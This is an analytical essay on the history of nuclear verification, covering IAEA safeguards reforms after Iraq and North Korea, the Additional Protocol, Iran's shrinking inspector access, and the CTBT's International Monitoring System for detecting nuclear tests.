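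South Africa cooperated with inspectors more than Iraq and North Korea did. It joined the NPT in July 1991 after years of running enrichment plants without full safeguards, and the IAEA's members asked the agency to check whether its declaration was complete. Inspectors went wherever they thought necessary and asked about a test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, which lay under a concrete pad used for vehicle repairs. Partly because of such questions, South Africa disclosed in 1993 that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. It then let inspectors interview the people who had run the programme. The IAEA found no sign that South Africa had left any nuclear material out of its declaration.

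### Early repairs

Blix began asking for stronger safeguards as soon as the facts about Iraq were known. The board could act fastest where the IAEA already had authority, and it made two decisions in February 1992.

The first reaffirmed the right to special inspections, including at undeclared places. The board added that these "should only occur on rare occasions". It did not mention intelligence from member states, which disappointed Germany and Belgium. Blix nevertheless used such intelligence in North Korea a year later.

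The second decision closed the 180-day gap. States were now expected to tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, and to add details as the design progressed. Germany and others objected that it would be hard to tell which early information was relevant, and several developing countries worried about the cost. Argentina and Brazil suggested supplying the information in stages, and the final text took that approach.

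In January 1992 the IAEA's staff proposed a plan to track nuclear trade. States would report exports, imports and production of nuclear material and sensitive equipment, and inspectors would check that imported equipment had reached a declared plant and stayed in use there. Members doubted that such checks would work or be worth the money. In February 1993 the board approved a much reduced version, a voluntary reporting scheme that covered exports and imports of nuclear material but only exports of equipment. It gave inspectors no new right to check the reports.

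Four years later this scheme became the model for a binding duty. The Additional Protocol requires states to report exports of equipment on the same list, but it does not provide for systematic verification. It also leaves out dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, although the United States had argued for including them. Through the voluntary scheme, states had found a form of reporting they could accept, and the binding version kept most of its limits.

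### Programme 93+2

In September 1992 Blix asked a standing group of outside safeguards experts for advice. They recommended environmental sampling, wider use of public and government information, and ideas from the new Chemical Weapons Convention. In December 1993 the IAEA set up Programme 93+2, named for its starting year and two-year mandate, to assess the cost, effectiveness and legality of these proposals. The core team consisted of a manager, six task officers and representatives of the legal and external relations divisions. It arranged trials of environmental sampling in twelve countries.

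The hardest legal question was whether the IAEA needed new powers. The existing agreements obliged it to ensure that safeguards applied to all peaceful nuclear material, so one could argue that they also gave it whatever powers it needed to do so. Spain leaned towards this view. Egypt preferred a restrictive reading, and France, speaking for the European Union, wanted states to consent explicitly to anything beyond the existing agreements. IAEA staff were cautious because each safeguards agreement is a contract with a state, and the IAEA cannot reinterpret it alone. Staff could have relied on voluntary cooperation, but states could withdraw it.

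In 1995 IAEA staff divided the measures into two groups. Part 1 needed no new law. It included environmental sampling wherever inspectors already had access, cameras and instruments that sent data remotely, unannounced routine inspections at agreed points, and more systematic use of public information. The board cleared the way for these in June 1995. Part 2, which included wider declarations and access to more places, would need each state's agreement.

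The board had already decided in March 1995 that the new safeguards system should verify that a state's declaration was both correct, meaning the declared material was where it should be, and complete, meaning the state had left nothing out.

Part 2 became narrower as states commented on it. The staff dropped a proposal that states describe industrial and military activities near nuclear sites, and another that they report nuclear research at universities. Brazil pointed out that one of its plants bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might become open to inspection. The staff replied that they did not expect to ask for access to such companies.

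Money and fairness came up at almost every meeting. Developing countries feared that stricter safeguards would use up funds meant for technical assistance. States without nuclear weapons asked why the new burden should fall on them alone, and the United States, Britain and France offered to accept some of the measures at their own civil plants. India and Pakistan rejected extending the measures to countries with item-specific safeguards.

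In June 1996, after twelve hours of debate over two days, the board handed the draft to a committee open to all member states, although the United States had wanted to approve it straight away. In the second volume of their history, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) count six complete drafts, three by the IAEA's staff and three by the committee's chairman. The committee worked from July 1996 to April 1997, and the board approved the committee's text without changes on 15 May 1997.

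Rosenthal and colleagues credit American leadership, Blix's persistence and the IAEA's technical staff, among other things. They also cite Oliver Meier's account of Germany's initial reluctance. Germany dropped its opposition only after President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl.

### What the protocol added

The Additional Protocol, published as INFCIRC/540, supplements a state's existing safeguards agreement. It is voluntary, and each state that accepts it concludes its own version with the IAEA.

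States that accept the Additional Protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, some nuclear waste, the use of every building on a nuclear site, and their plans for nuclear energy. They must also describe certain research and manufacturing, even if it involves no nuclear material. This requirement could have covered Iraq's centrifuge workshops, if Iraq had declared them. If a state omits a workshop, the IAEA may still notice that the state's declaration conflicts with another country's export report or a scientific article.

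Inspectors can also go to more places. On a nuclear site they may enter any building, which would have made it much harder to hide a programme next to the inspected reactors at Tuwaitha. Elsewhere they may visit mines, closed plants and other declared locations, and may ask to take environmental samples at places the state has not declared. If the state cannot provide access to some of these places, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the IAEA's questions in another way. This wording protects private property and constitutional rights, but an uncooperative state can also use it to dispute access.

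Inspectors have a right to wider access, but they do not routinely go everywhere. An IAEA booklet from 2002 says that the agency's governing bodies did not want inspectors to use this access in a "mechanistic or systematic" way. At many places inspectors need a question or an inconsistency to pursue, so the protocol works best near known nuclear sites. A secret plant far from those sites would still be hard to find without a lead from intelligence, satellite images or trade records.

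The IAEA can now combine this information into a conclusion about the whole country. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone, it reports that it has found no diversion of declared material. Where the protocol is also in force, it aims to say whether the state has any undeclared nuclear material or activities. Inspectors cannot directly prove that there are none, so the IAEA bases its judgement on whether declarations, samples, trade reports and visits are consistent with one another.

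Writing a separate protocol may have weakened the IAEA's case for using stronger measures under the 1971 agreement alone. The committee avoided deciding which measures that agreement already allowed, since the argument could have been long and inconclusive. *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (Arms Control Law, 2014) quotes Rosenthal and colleagues, who conclude that the protocol's existence suggests, at least politically, that the IAEA lacks the protocol's powers in states that have not accepted it. Lawyers still disagree about this, but a state that refuses the protocol can now cite it as evidence that the older agreement requires less.

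### How much the existing agency mattered

In *Proactive or Reactive*, Mayhew classifies the reforms of 1991 to 1997 as a reaction to Iraq and North Korea. The timing supports this. The board could have asked for earlier design information or encouraged special inspections at any time in the previous twenty years, but it did both only after the discoveries in Iraq, within a year. The will to act had been missing until those discoveries, and safeguards had contributed little to them.

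Before the Iraq and North Korea cases, states at a 1990 conference to review the NPT had drafted recommendations for strengthening safeguards but did not formally adopt them. Mayhew thinks it conceivable that some measures would have followed even without the two cases, which is plausible for modest ones. But even after Iraq, states removed most of the checks from the trade-reporting plan and insisted that special inspections should be rare. Without Iraq and North Korea, they would probably have agreed to much less than the protocol.

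The build-up claim better explains what happened once states wanted change. The IAEA had a team in Iraq within six weeks of resolution 687, partly because it could draw on experienced inspectors who had worked together. At the same time, a new United Nations commission had to look for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons. According to Thorne, its missile and chemical teams took longer to train and organise, and followed many of the precedents the first nuclear team had set.

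Existing legal powers also helped. The 1971 model agreement allowed inspectors to use "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". In 1995 this clause gave the IAEA a legal basis for environmental sampling without a new treaty, although its drafters could hardly have foreseen the analysis of single dust particles. States could also bargain regularly at the IAEA's board, which discussed stronger safeguards at almost every meeting from 1991 to 1996. Mayhew thinks this consultation may have mattered most in making the response effective.

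The practical lessons are harder to credit to the earlier safeguards. In Iraq the IAEA learned to use environmental samples and intelligence and to study a country's programme as a whole, but under a mandate the Security Council had imposed on a defeated state. Rosenthal and colleagues also note that defeat left Iraq unable to influence the IAEA's debates. Ordinary safeguards contributed more in North Korea, where inspectors collected the decisive samples under a standard agreement. South Africa cooperated freely, but in both countries the IAEA was already applying what it had learned in Iraq.

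The Chemical Weapons Convention is a difficult case for the build-up claim. It opened for signature in January 1993 with inspection rights that the IAEA's staff wanted to copy, including access to places a state had not declared. The states that negotiated it had no existing chemical inspection agency to build on. They may have learned from nuclear safeguards, so the two cases are not independent, but states can evidently write demanding inspection rules without first running a weak system in the same field.

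The evidence suggests that the IAEA's existing staff and legal powers made the response in the 1990s faster, but it cannot show whether states would have reached similar rules without them. The commission for Iraq's other weapons was a new body, and it began inspecting within months because the Security Council gave it coercive powers. But nobody after 1991 had to build a new permanent inspection system for more than a hundred consenting states. Without the IAEA, that might have taken decades. States might also have written stricter rules, since they would have had no older agreements to rely on.

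## Where nuclear safeguards stopped growing or lost ground

The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave the IAEA wider powers, but only in states that accepted it, so the agency has had to persuade states one at a time. In Iran, it has since lost most of the access it once had. Some weak rules from the 1970s stayed in force long after the IAEA's board had agreed that they were a problem.

### Exemptions for states with little material

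More than half of the states under comprehensive safeguards have a small quantities protocol, which spares countries with almost no nuclear material most of the usual procedures. Under the 1974 standard text, a state qualified if it had no material in a nuclear facility and held no more than one kilogram of special fissionable material (essentially plutonium and enriched uranium), ten tons of natural uranium and twenty tons of thorium.

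The 1974 text also suspended the state's duty to send an initial report and the IAEA's right to inspect. The IAEA therefore could not check whether a state qualified, at the start or later. Mayhew adds that a state could hold nuclear material below the limits without the IAEA knowing, and that Iraq had shown such small amounts could be useful in weapons work.

IAEA staff discussed the weakness among themselves in the 1990s but did not formally raise it with the board until their report on safeguards for 2003. In May 2005 the Director General told the board it could either stop approving these protocols and encourage states to give up existing ones, or correct the text. The board agreed in June that the weakness was real but did not choose a remedy. Members also discussed whether to act on a structural flaw alone or wait until a particular country caused trouble.

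In September, after a seminar eased worries about cost, they adopted a corrected text that restores the initial report and the right to inspect. The exemption now ends when a state decides to build a nuclear facility, rather than when material arrives there.

In this case the IAEA improved safeguards without a scandal. Mayhew credits the staff for coming to the board prepared, with a clear explanation of the flaw and specific ways to fix it. But the board could change only the model text, and each state with the old text had to agree to the new one. When Mayhew wrote, nearly two decades later, 26 had not.

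By June 2025, the number of states on the old text had fallen to 13, and 86 were on the new one, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Five states had switched in the previous year, and Saudi Arabia had given up its protocol altogether, which brought it under the ordinary inspection rules.

The IAEA also drew no safeguards conclusion for 2024 about any of the 15 states then on the old text, according to figures from Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA. For 2023, it had not withheld a conclusion from any state for being on the old text. The IAEA explained that it had no initial report from these states and no right to check anything there, and that they had had many years to change. All of this had been true for decades, so the earlier favourable conclusions had rested on very little evidence.

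It is too early to tell how much this pressure helps. At least eleven of Mayhew's 26 states had changed before the IAEA published its first blank conclusions, so persuasion may explain most of the changes. The IAEA's members took 31 years to correct the exemption on paper, and 20 years later they still had not removed it everywhere.

### A committee that agreed on nothing

In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked on Pakistan's bomb, admitted on television to running a network that trafficked in nuclear weapons technology. A week later President George W. Bush proposed a special committee of the IAEA's board, made up of governments "in good standing with the IAEA", to strengthen safeguards.

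The board created the committee in June 2005, but with many conditions. Any interested member state could join. The committee could only make recommendations, had two years to do so, and could not reopen the decisions of the committee that had drafted the Additional Protocol. It also could not adopt anything that would make states more reluctant to accept that protocol.

The last condition is a problem for the claim that weak early checks lead to stronger ones. Because the protocol was voluntary, members who wanted more states to join had a reason not to ask for anything further. The condition may have been sensible, given how many states were still undecided, but it meant that the terms agreed in 1997 limited the next agreement.

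The new body, known as Committee 25, first met in November 2005. IAEA staff suggested fairly modest measures:

- more laboratory capacity for environmental samples
- better access to satellite images
- voluntary reports from governments about suspicious purchases and refused exports

Delegates complained that the papers had come too late and argued at length about who would pay. Some members wanted working groups for the technical questions, but others blocked the idea. At the committee's request, the staff put the proposals, largely unchanged, into a single list. In February 2007 the chairperson reported that members could not agree on the wording of any recommendation.

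Mayhew blames the politics of the time, among other things. The United States had proposed the committee two years after invading Iraq, and many governments distrusted the initiative from the start. States without nuclear weapons had also come out of the May 2005 NPT review conference frustrated at the slow pace of disarmament. Developing countries resisted any proposal that seemed to add to their obligations and insisted that no decision affect the budget. Middle Eastern countries kept bringing up Israel's nuclear status.

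The vague mandate made this worse. Committee 25 had no draft, whereas the committee of 1996–97 had started with a draft protocol that followed years of consultation. In Committee 25's last substantive meeting, delegates were still asking for a programme of work.

I find the mandate the more convincing explanation.

The same board, in the same political climate, approved the corrected small quantities protocol only three months after it created the committee. The board was considering a finished remedy for a single flaw.

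Discoveries in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s led to the Additional Protocol, but this episode shows that a shock does not always bring reform. Khan's confession was a shock too, and this committee produced nothing comparable. Within months of the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's own staff had put specific proposals to the board. This time, the request for a committee to look for proposals came from one member state, which many others distrusted.

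### A protocol that states can refuse

Some states wanted the Additional Protocol to be compulsory. According to Mayhew, those who insisted on keeping it voluntary did so mainly to ensure the board would approve it.

About three-quarters of the states under comprehensive safeguards have since brought the protocol into force. The total was 138 at the end of 2025, and Guinea and Somalia raised it to 140 in 2026. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* reports that the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of the 138 states, and was still evaluating the other 63.

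These evaluations can take years. The number of favourable conclusions barely changed, from 74 for 2023 to 75 for both 2024 and 2025. A state can also lose the conclusion through no fault of its own. The IAEA could not draw it for Ukraine because the war kept inspectors from verifying some declared material.

Once a state receives this conclusion, the IAEA can relax some routine checks on its less sensitive material, under an arrangement called integrated safeguards. The board accepted the framework in 2002 with little discussion, partly because it was expected to save money.

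The IAEA now plans its work in such states by listing the ways each could obtain material for a bomb. Staff estimate how long each way would take, and concentrate on the quick ones and those that involve the most sensitive material. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied its latest version of this method to 45 states. The checks have become better targeted, but in almost all of these states the IAEA expected to make no more field visits than before, since the work had to fit within existing resources.

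Saudi Arabia is an important holdout. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, reports that its planned nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States does not include the protocol. The agreement, which American lawmakers have yet to approve, also does not prohibit enrichment or reprocessing. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, called its inspection terms "very satisfactory". According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Short notice makes it harder to hide something at a declared plant, but it would have done little about Iraq's main weapons plants in the 1980s, which Iraq had not declared.

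In the 1960s many states accepted inspections because exporters demanded them. The United States has similar leverage over Saudi Arabia, and if it approves the deal as planned, it will give up a good opportunity to insist on the protocol.

Other holdouts have objections that better inspection methods would not remove. Brazil said in its 2008 national defence strategy that it would not accept additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. Egypt has long objected to taking on further obligations while Israel remains outside the treaty.

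The voluntary approach has worked well, measured by how many states have accepted the Additional Protocol. But a state that doesn't want nuclear weapons gives up little by accepting it, and the states that refuse include some where the IAEA most wants it.

### Iran's changing terms of access

Iran has been under comprehensive safeguards since May 1974. In 2002 the IAEA began to investigate nuclear work that Iran had not declared. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and agreed to apply it provisionally, pending ratification. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2006, when the IAEA's board decided to report the country to the Security Council, and has never ratified it.

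Inspectors gained much more access under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its programme in exchange for sanctions relief. Iran again applied the protocol provisionally. It also let inspectors into the workshops that made, assembled and tested centrifuges, the machines it uses to enrich uranium. Ordinary accounting does not cover such workshops, as Iraq had shown. A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges, and inspectors who know how many a country has made can look for any that are missing.

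The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In February 2021 Iran withdrew most of the additional access. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that Iran stopped updating its declarations under the protocol, that inspectors could no longer use the protocol to visit other sites, and that they lost access to the centrifuge workshops. It also reports that Iran stopped giving early notice of new plants, although the IAEA considers such notice a legal duty. In effect, Iran went back to the 180-day rule that the board had replaced in 1992.

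Inspectors continued to visit Iran's declared facilities under the 1974 agreement for another four years. The binding agreement thus lasted longer than the provisional arrangements, which Iran had treated as concessions it could take back. Iran also used its nuclear programme to answer pressure from the board. After a critical resolution in November 2024, it announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

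On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) notes that Iran also accused the Director General of bias.

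In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities by November. The board then passed another resolution, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped once more.

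After the United States and Iran reached an interim accord in June 2026, Grossi said that it gave his inspectors access, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in. By November, Iran was refusing even to discuss monitoring, while the United States was threatening further attacks.

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, but in the latest quarter inspectors visited only those at Bushehr, where a power station runs on Russian fuel. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that four Western governments complained that there had been no reliable knowledge of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Inspectors have never visited one declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan. They were due there on the day the bombing began in June 2025, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it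 contains nuclear material.

Iran has also complained about confidentiality. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a letter in which Iran objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and warned against misuse of what the IAEA learns. Iran may also find it useful to keep others uncertain about its uranium. But other states can see that Iran was bombed while under inspection, and some may decide that detailed declarations would help an attacker. If so, early access could make later access harder, even where inspectors had done nothing wrong.

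### What the IAEA could still use

When inspectors left Iran, they had a fairly precise record of its uranium. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the IAEA calculated the rest from Iran's reports and the plants' past output. The total contains up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

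Any future declaration will have to fit these figures. Grossi has said that inspectors would first check whether the IAEA's seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

The IAEA knows from the record how much uranium to look for, but not where it is. Inspectors would normally check such material every month. As the bombing started, Iran told the IAEA it had taken unspecified "special measures" to protect its material and equipment, so it may have moved some of the uranium. If bombs buried or scattered part of the stock, inspectors may struggle to tell an accidental loss from a diversion.

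The IAEA has had no up-to-date count of Iran's centrifuges since 2021. Even if it accounted for all the known uranium, it would therefore not know whether Iran had the centrifuges for a secret plant. Old records become less useful the faster the thing they describe can change, and a country can build many centrifuges in five years.

Satellite images have filled a small part of the gap. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial images showed vehicles regularly at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images gave the IAEA a specific reason to ask for a visit, but could not show what the vehicles were carrying. Analysts knew which entrance to watch because inspectors had earlier recorded what Iran kept there.

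The agency also kept its expertise. Its May 2025 assessment drew on its investigations in Iran from 2002 to 2015 and again from 2019, which Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) trace in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. By then inspectors had been without the protocol's powers for four years, but the IAEA could still present clear evidence of past violations involving four undeclared locations, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. The agency found no evidence of a current secret programme, but with reduced access it could not rule one out.

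Syria is a more hopeful long-running case. After the fall of Bashar al-Assad, its new government helped the IAEA resolve questions that had been open for fifteen years. The UK government praised these steps in *Syria* (2026), and in September 2026 the IAEA took Syria's non-compliance off its agenda, as the Syrian state news agency reported in *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (Fares, 2026). The new government's decision to cooperate was decisive, but the IAEA already had a list of unanswered questions and people who could judge the answers.

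## The nuclear-test monitoring network built before its treaty took force

The International Monitoring System records the shock waves, sounds and radioactive traces of nuclear explosions, so it has been an outcome check from the start. Scientists worked out much of its design over twenty years, and for most of that time governments were not negotiating a treaty. Governments have since spent more than $3 billion on the organisation that builds and runs it, although the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is still not in force. If early work on verification leads to stronger verification later, the effect should be visible in this case.

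### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Explosions in the air or the sea are fairly easy to detect. A blast deep underground can trap its radioactive debris, and then only seismometers can detect the blast from far away. Seismometers also record earthquakes constantly, so the hard part is telling them from explosions.

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, which produces strong compression waves, which arrive first, and comparatively weak shear and surface waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and the shear and surface waves are much stronger. Analysts compare the strengths of these waves to tell explosions from earthquakes. They also estimate the depth, since an event 30 kilometres down cannot be a bomb. Both methods work less well on small events, because background noise may drown out everything except the first wave.

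Early claims about what seismometers could do were unreliable. In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first fully contained underground test, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tonnes of chemical explosive). Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, recounts that the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that nobody had detected it more than 400 kilometres away. After seismologists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a reading in Alaska. The new figure was also doubtful, because the Alaskan instrument had recorded many other signals of similar size that day.

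In 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva to discuss how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. British delegates proposed about 170 land stations, which would have identified 90 per cent of the earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the unidentified events. The Soviet Union estimated that there would be 20 of these a year, and the United States estimated 100. Disagreement over such inspections kept underground tests out of the 1963 ban. Better seismology would have reduced the number of unidentified events in dispute.

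The United States wanted to watch Soviet tests for its own purposes, so it paid for much of the research, spending about $450 million by 1970. In 1968 it agreed with Norway to build a large seismic array there, on rock that carried signals from the Soviet Union well. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna explain how such an array works in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. A computer shifts the recordings from many seismometers in time so that a wave from one direction lines up in all of them, then adds them together. The signal grows with each recording added, while the random noise partly cancels out. The Norwegian array had 132 short-period instruments, so the signal would ideally stand out about eleven times more clearly than with one (the square root of 132).

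Seismologists could also check their methods against real explosions, since the nuclear powers set off more than 2,000, many of them at known test sites. Developers of AI safety tests have far fewer confirmed disasters to check their results against.

### Twenty years of practice in Geneva

Scientists continued to meet occasionally in Geneva, with little result. After a meeting in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that the work needed a permanent group with a clear mandate. In July 1976 governments created such a group, the Group of Scientific Experts, under the disarmament conference in Geneva. It was to specify a global network of seismic stations, the links between them, and centres to process the data, but it had no treaty to verify and no authority to build anything.

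Soviet scientists missed the group's first session but had joined by the summer of 1977, and Chinese scientists were attending by 1986. Governments gave the group long mandates and let it choose its own leaders. National institutes supplied most of its resources.

The group began with what countries were willing and able to send. It divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short summary of each signal, including its arrival time and strength. Level II was the full recording, which a country would send only on request. In early trials in 1978, analysts read the summaries off their seismograms by eye and sent them by telex over the network that weather services used. According to Console, these small trials mainly tested whether the messages got through, not what they contained.

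The group then ran three global tests, mainly on natural earthquakes:

| Test | What participants exchanged | Where they analysed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Level I summaries, mostly over weather-service links | Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1991 | Summaries and full recordings, about 3.1 megabytes a day, by satellite and other fast links | The same four centres |
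| 1995–2000 | Recordings from over 200 facilities, some of them in real time | One prototype centre, in Arlington |

The group proposed a system of several equal data centres in 1987 and tried it out in 1991, but switched to a single centre for the last test. More than 50 countries ran stations, sent data or supplied staff. The centre's analysts published reviewed bulletins every day, which eventually listed 99,212 events, or more than 50 a day.

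Much of this went into the treaty. The plan for the last test called for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations, and the treaty provides for 50 and 120. Primary stations send data continuously and auxiliary stations send them on request, which resembles the group's division between routine and requested data. The treaty also provides for one international data centre, in Vienna, which had taken over the prototype's software by early 2002. Many members of the group moved to Vienna as staff or delegates.

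This history supports the part of the build-up claim about institutions. When negotiations opened in 1994, diplomats had a tested design and people who knew how to run it, and they finished in less than three years. Ringdal and two colleagues write that the negotiators drew heavily on the group's results. All three took part in the group's work and may overrate it, but its last test and the treaty are clearly similar.

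Political change, rather than the group's work, led to the negotiations, which began after the group had been meeting for about eighteen years. In August 1986, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings. Two years later, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. Without the group, negotiators would probably still have wanted a treaty in 1994, but would have known much less about how to verify it.

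### How the network could start without the treaty

The negotiations in Geneva ended in August 1996 without the unanimous agreement that the conference's rules required. Supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. The CTBT cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, so any one of them can block it. All 44 took part in the 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors.

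A treaty that is not in force cannot normally make anyone pay for it. The signatories got around this on 19 November 1996 by setting up a Preparatory Commission, generally known as the CTBTO. According to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), the Commission's task is to have the verification system ready to work on the day the treaty takes effect. A global network has to be built and tested before it is ready, so the mandate includes running the stations and the data centre "provisionally".

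Every state that signs the treaty becomes a member of the Commission. The United States and China therefore take part in its decisions and owe contributions to its budget, though neither has ratified the treaty. The Commission's 2025 budget was $139 million. From 1997 to 2025 it received the equivalent of about $3.15 billion and spent about 80 per cent of that on verification.

The completed network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Seismic stations monitor for underground explosions and hydroacoustic stations for underwater ones. Infrasound stations record air-pressure waves too low in frequency for people to hear. Radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive particles, and 40 of them should also detect radioactive gases.

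The stations stand on the territory of 89 states, and the Commission needs each host's cooperation. By mid-2023 it had signed formal agreements with 50 of them, and 42 of those agreements were in force. The agreements cover matters such as customs clearance and tax on equipment, which can otherwise delay repairs. The Commission certifies a station once it meets the Commission's technical specifications. It certified the first, the Norwegian array, in 2000.

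By July 2026 the CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 facilities, according to its announcement, reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). It had certified 303 by November 2021, so progress has become very slow. The CTBTO attributes recent progress in some difficult countries to political agreements, which suggests that the remaining obstacles are not all technical.

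Signatories can receive the data and the centre's analyses whether or not they have ratified. By 2025 about 2,000 people in 153 states had access. This arrangement helped the Commission build a global network early, but it also means that access to the data is not a reason to ratify.

Under the CTBT, governments judge for themselves whether anyone has broken the treaty, using the network's data and any information from their own intelligence services. The CTBTO does not make that judgment, whereas IAEA staff draw conclusions about each country. A small state needs its own experts to judge compliance. When Norway ratified the treaty in 1999, its parliament gave the job to NORSAR, the institute that ran the array, and told the government to act as if the treaty were in force.

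### What the network has detected

The network was still at an early stage when it detected the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998. Its best-known results come from North Korea, which announced six tests between October 2006 and September 2017. Twenty-two seismic stations helped locate the first test and 189 helped locate the sixth. The area that probably contained the explosion shrank from 880 square kilometres to 109, partly because of new stations and partly because the last explosion was larger.

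Even the first location would have been useful to inspectors, because the whole area would have fitted within the treaty's limit of 1,000 square kilometres for a single inspection.

The CTBTO reports magnitudes of 4.08 for the first test and 6.07 for the sixth, which means that the ground waves were about a hundred times larger. To estimate the yield, seismologists often use a rule of this kind for hard rock:

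magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

One estimate puts North Korea's first nuclear test at about 0.3 kilotons and its sixth at about 145. Other estimates differ because the depth of the explosion and the type of rock also affect the seismic signal, but most put the first test below one kiloton and the sixth between 100 and 250.

Seismic waves can show that an explosion took place, but not that it was nuclear. To confirm that it was nuclear, analysts look for radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of the rock. A station in Canada detected traces about two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, and one in Japan did more than seven weeks after the February 2013 test. No station detected any after the 2009 test. If a state seals its test tunnel well, the network may have only seismic evidence.

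These were fairly easy cases, because North Korea announced its tests and national networks also recorded them. The international network helped mainly by giving every signatory the same data within hours, including those that would not have trusted an American or Russian report. A small explosion that a state tries to hide is a harder case.

### Why governments keep paying

The stations' data also have civil uses. The stations recorded the Indian Ocean earthquake of December 2004, whose tsunami killed more than 200,000 people, and the Commission later began supplying data to tsunami-warning centres. In 2011 radionuclide stations tracked radioactive material released from the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Researchers have also used the data to study whale migration and the climate.

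A government with no nuclear rivals to watch may care more about tsunami warnings than test explosions, and such civil uses give it a reason to host a station and train staff to run it. These uses probably help explain why so many countries take part. They are a weaker explanation for why the network exists, because governments had already been paying for it for eight years before the 2004 tsunami. The largest contributors are also wealthy countries with good earthquake monitoring of their own, and they could buy seismic data for civil purposes at a much lower cost than funding 337 facilities and an inspection division.

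Security is likely to matter more to them. The United States, for example, has never ratified the treaty but has given software and other in-kind contributions to the data centre. In return, it gets data from countries where it could hardly install its own instruments, and evidence that other governments are more likely to believe.

Neither reason guarantees enough money. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that the European Union is concerned about a budget with no growth in cash terms and has appealed to states that are behind with their contributions. Starting early left governments with a permanent bill, because old equipment needs replacing whether or not the treaty takes effect. In 2024 the primary seismic stations supplied about 88 per cent of the data they should have, and the auxiliary seismic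 stations, which host countries maintain at their own expense, supplied 84 per cent.

### Explosions too small to identify

The CTBT bans nuclear explosions of any size, but the network cannot reliably identify the smallest. According to CTBTO (2026), the network's present threshold is about 500 tonnes of TNT, or roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. That is a tenth of the 5-kiloton level that experts discussed in 1958. The threshold can be lower still in regions with many nearby stations.

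A state can also muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The explosion then mostly compresses air and crushes much less rock, so it sends out weaker waves. This technique, known as decoupling, can weaken the signal about seventyfold in good conditions. An international study in 1969 already identified it as a particular difficulty for yields below a kiloton. Larger explosions need much larger cavities, which are harder to dig and to hide.

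In 2026 the United States accused China and Russia of conducting very small nuclear tests. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) notes that neither accusation has been independently confirmed. The United States gave a date for an alleged Chinese test, 22 June 2020, so others could check the records.

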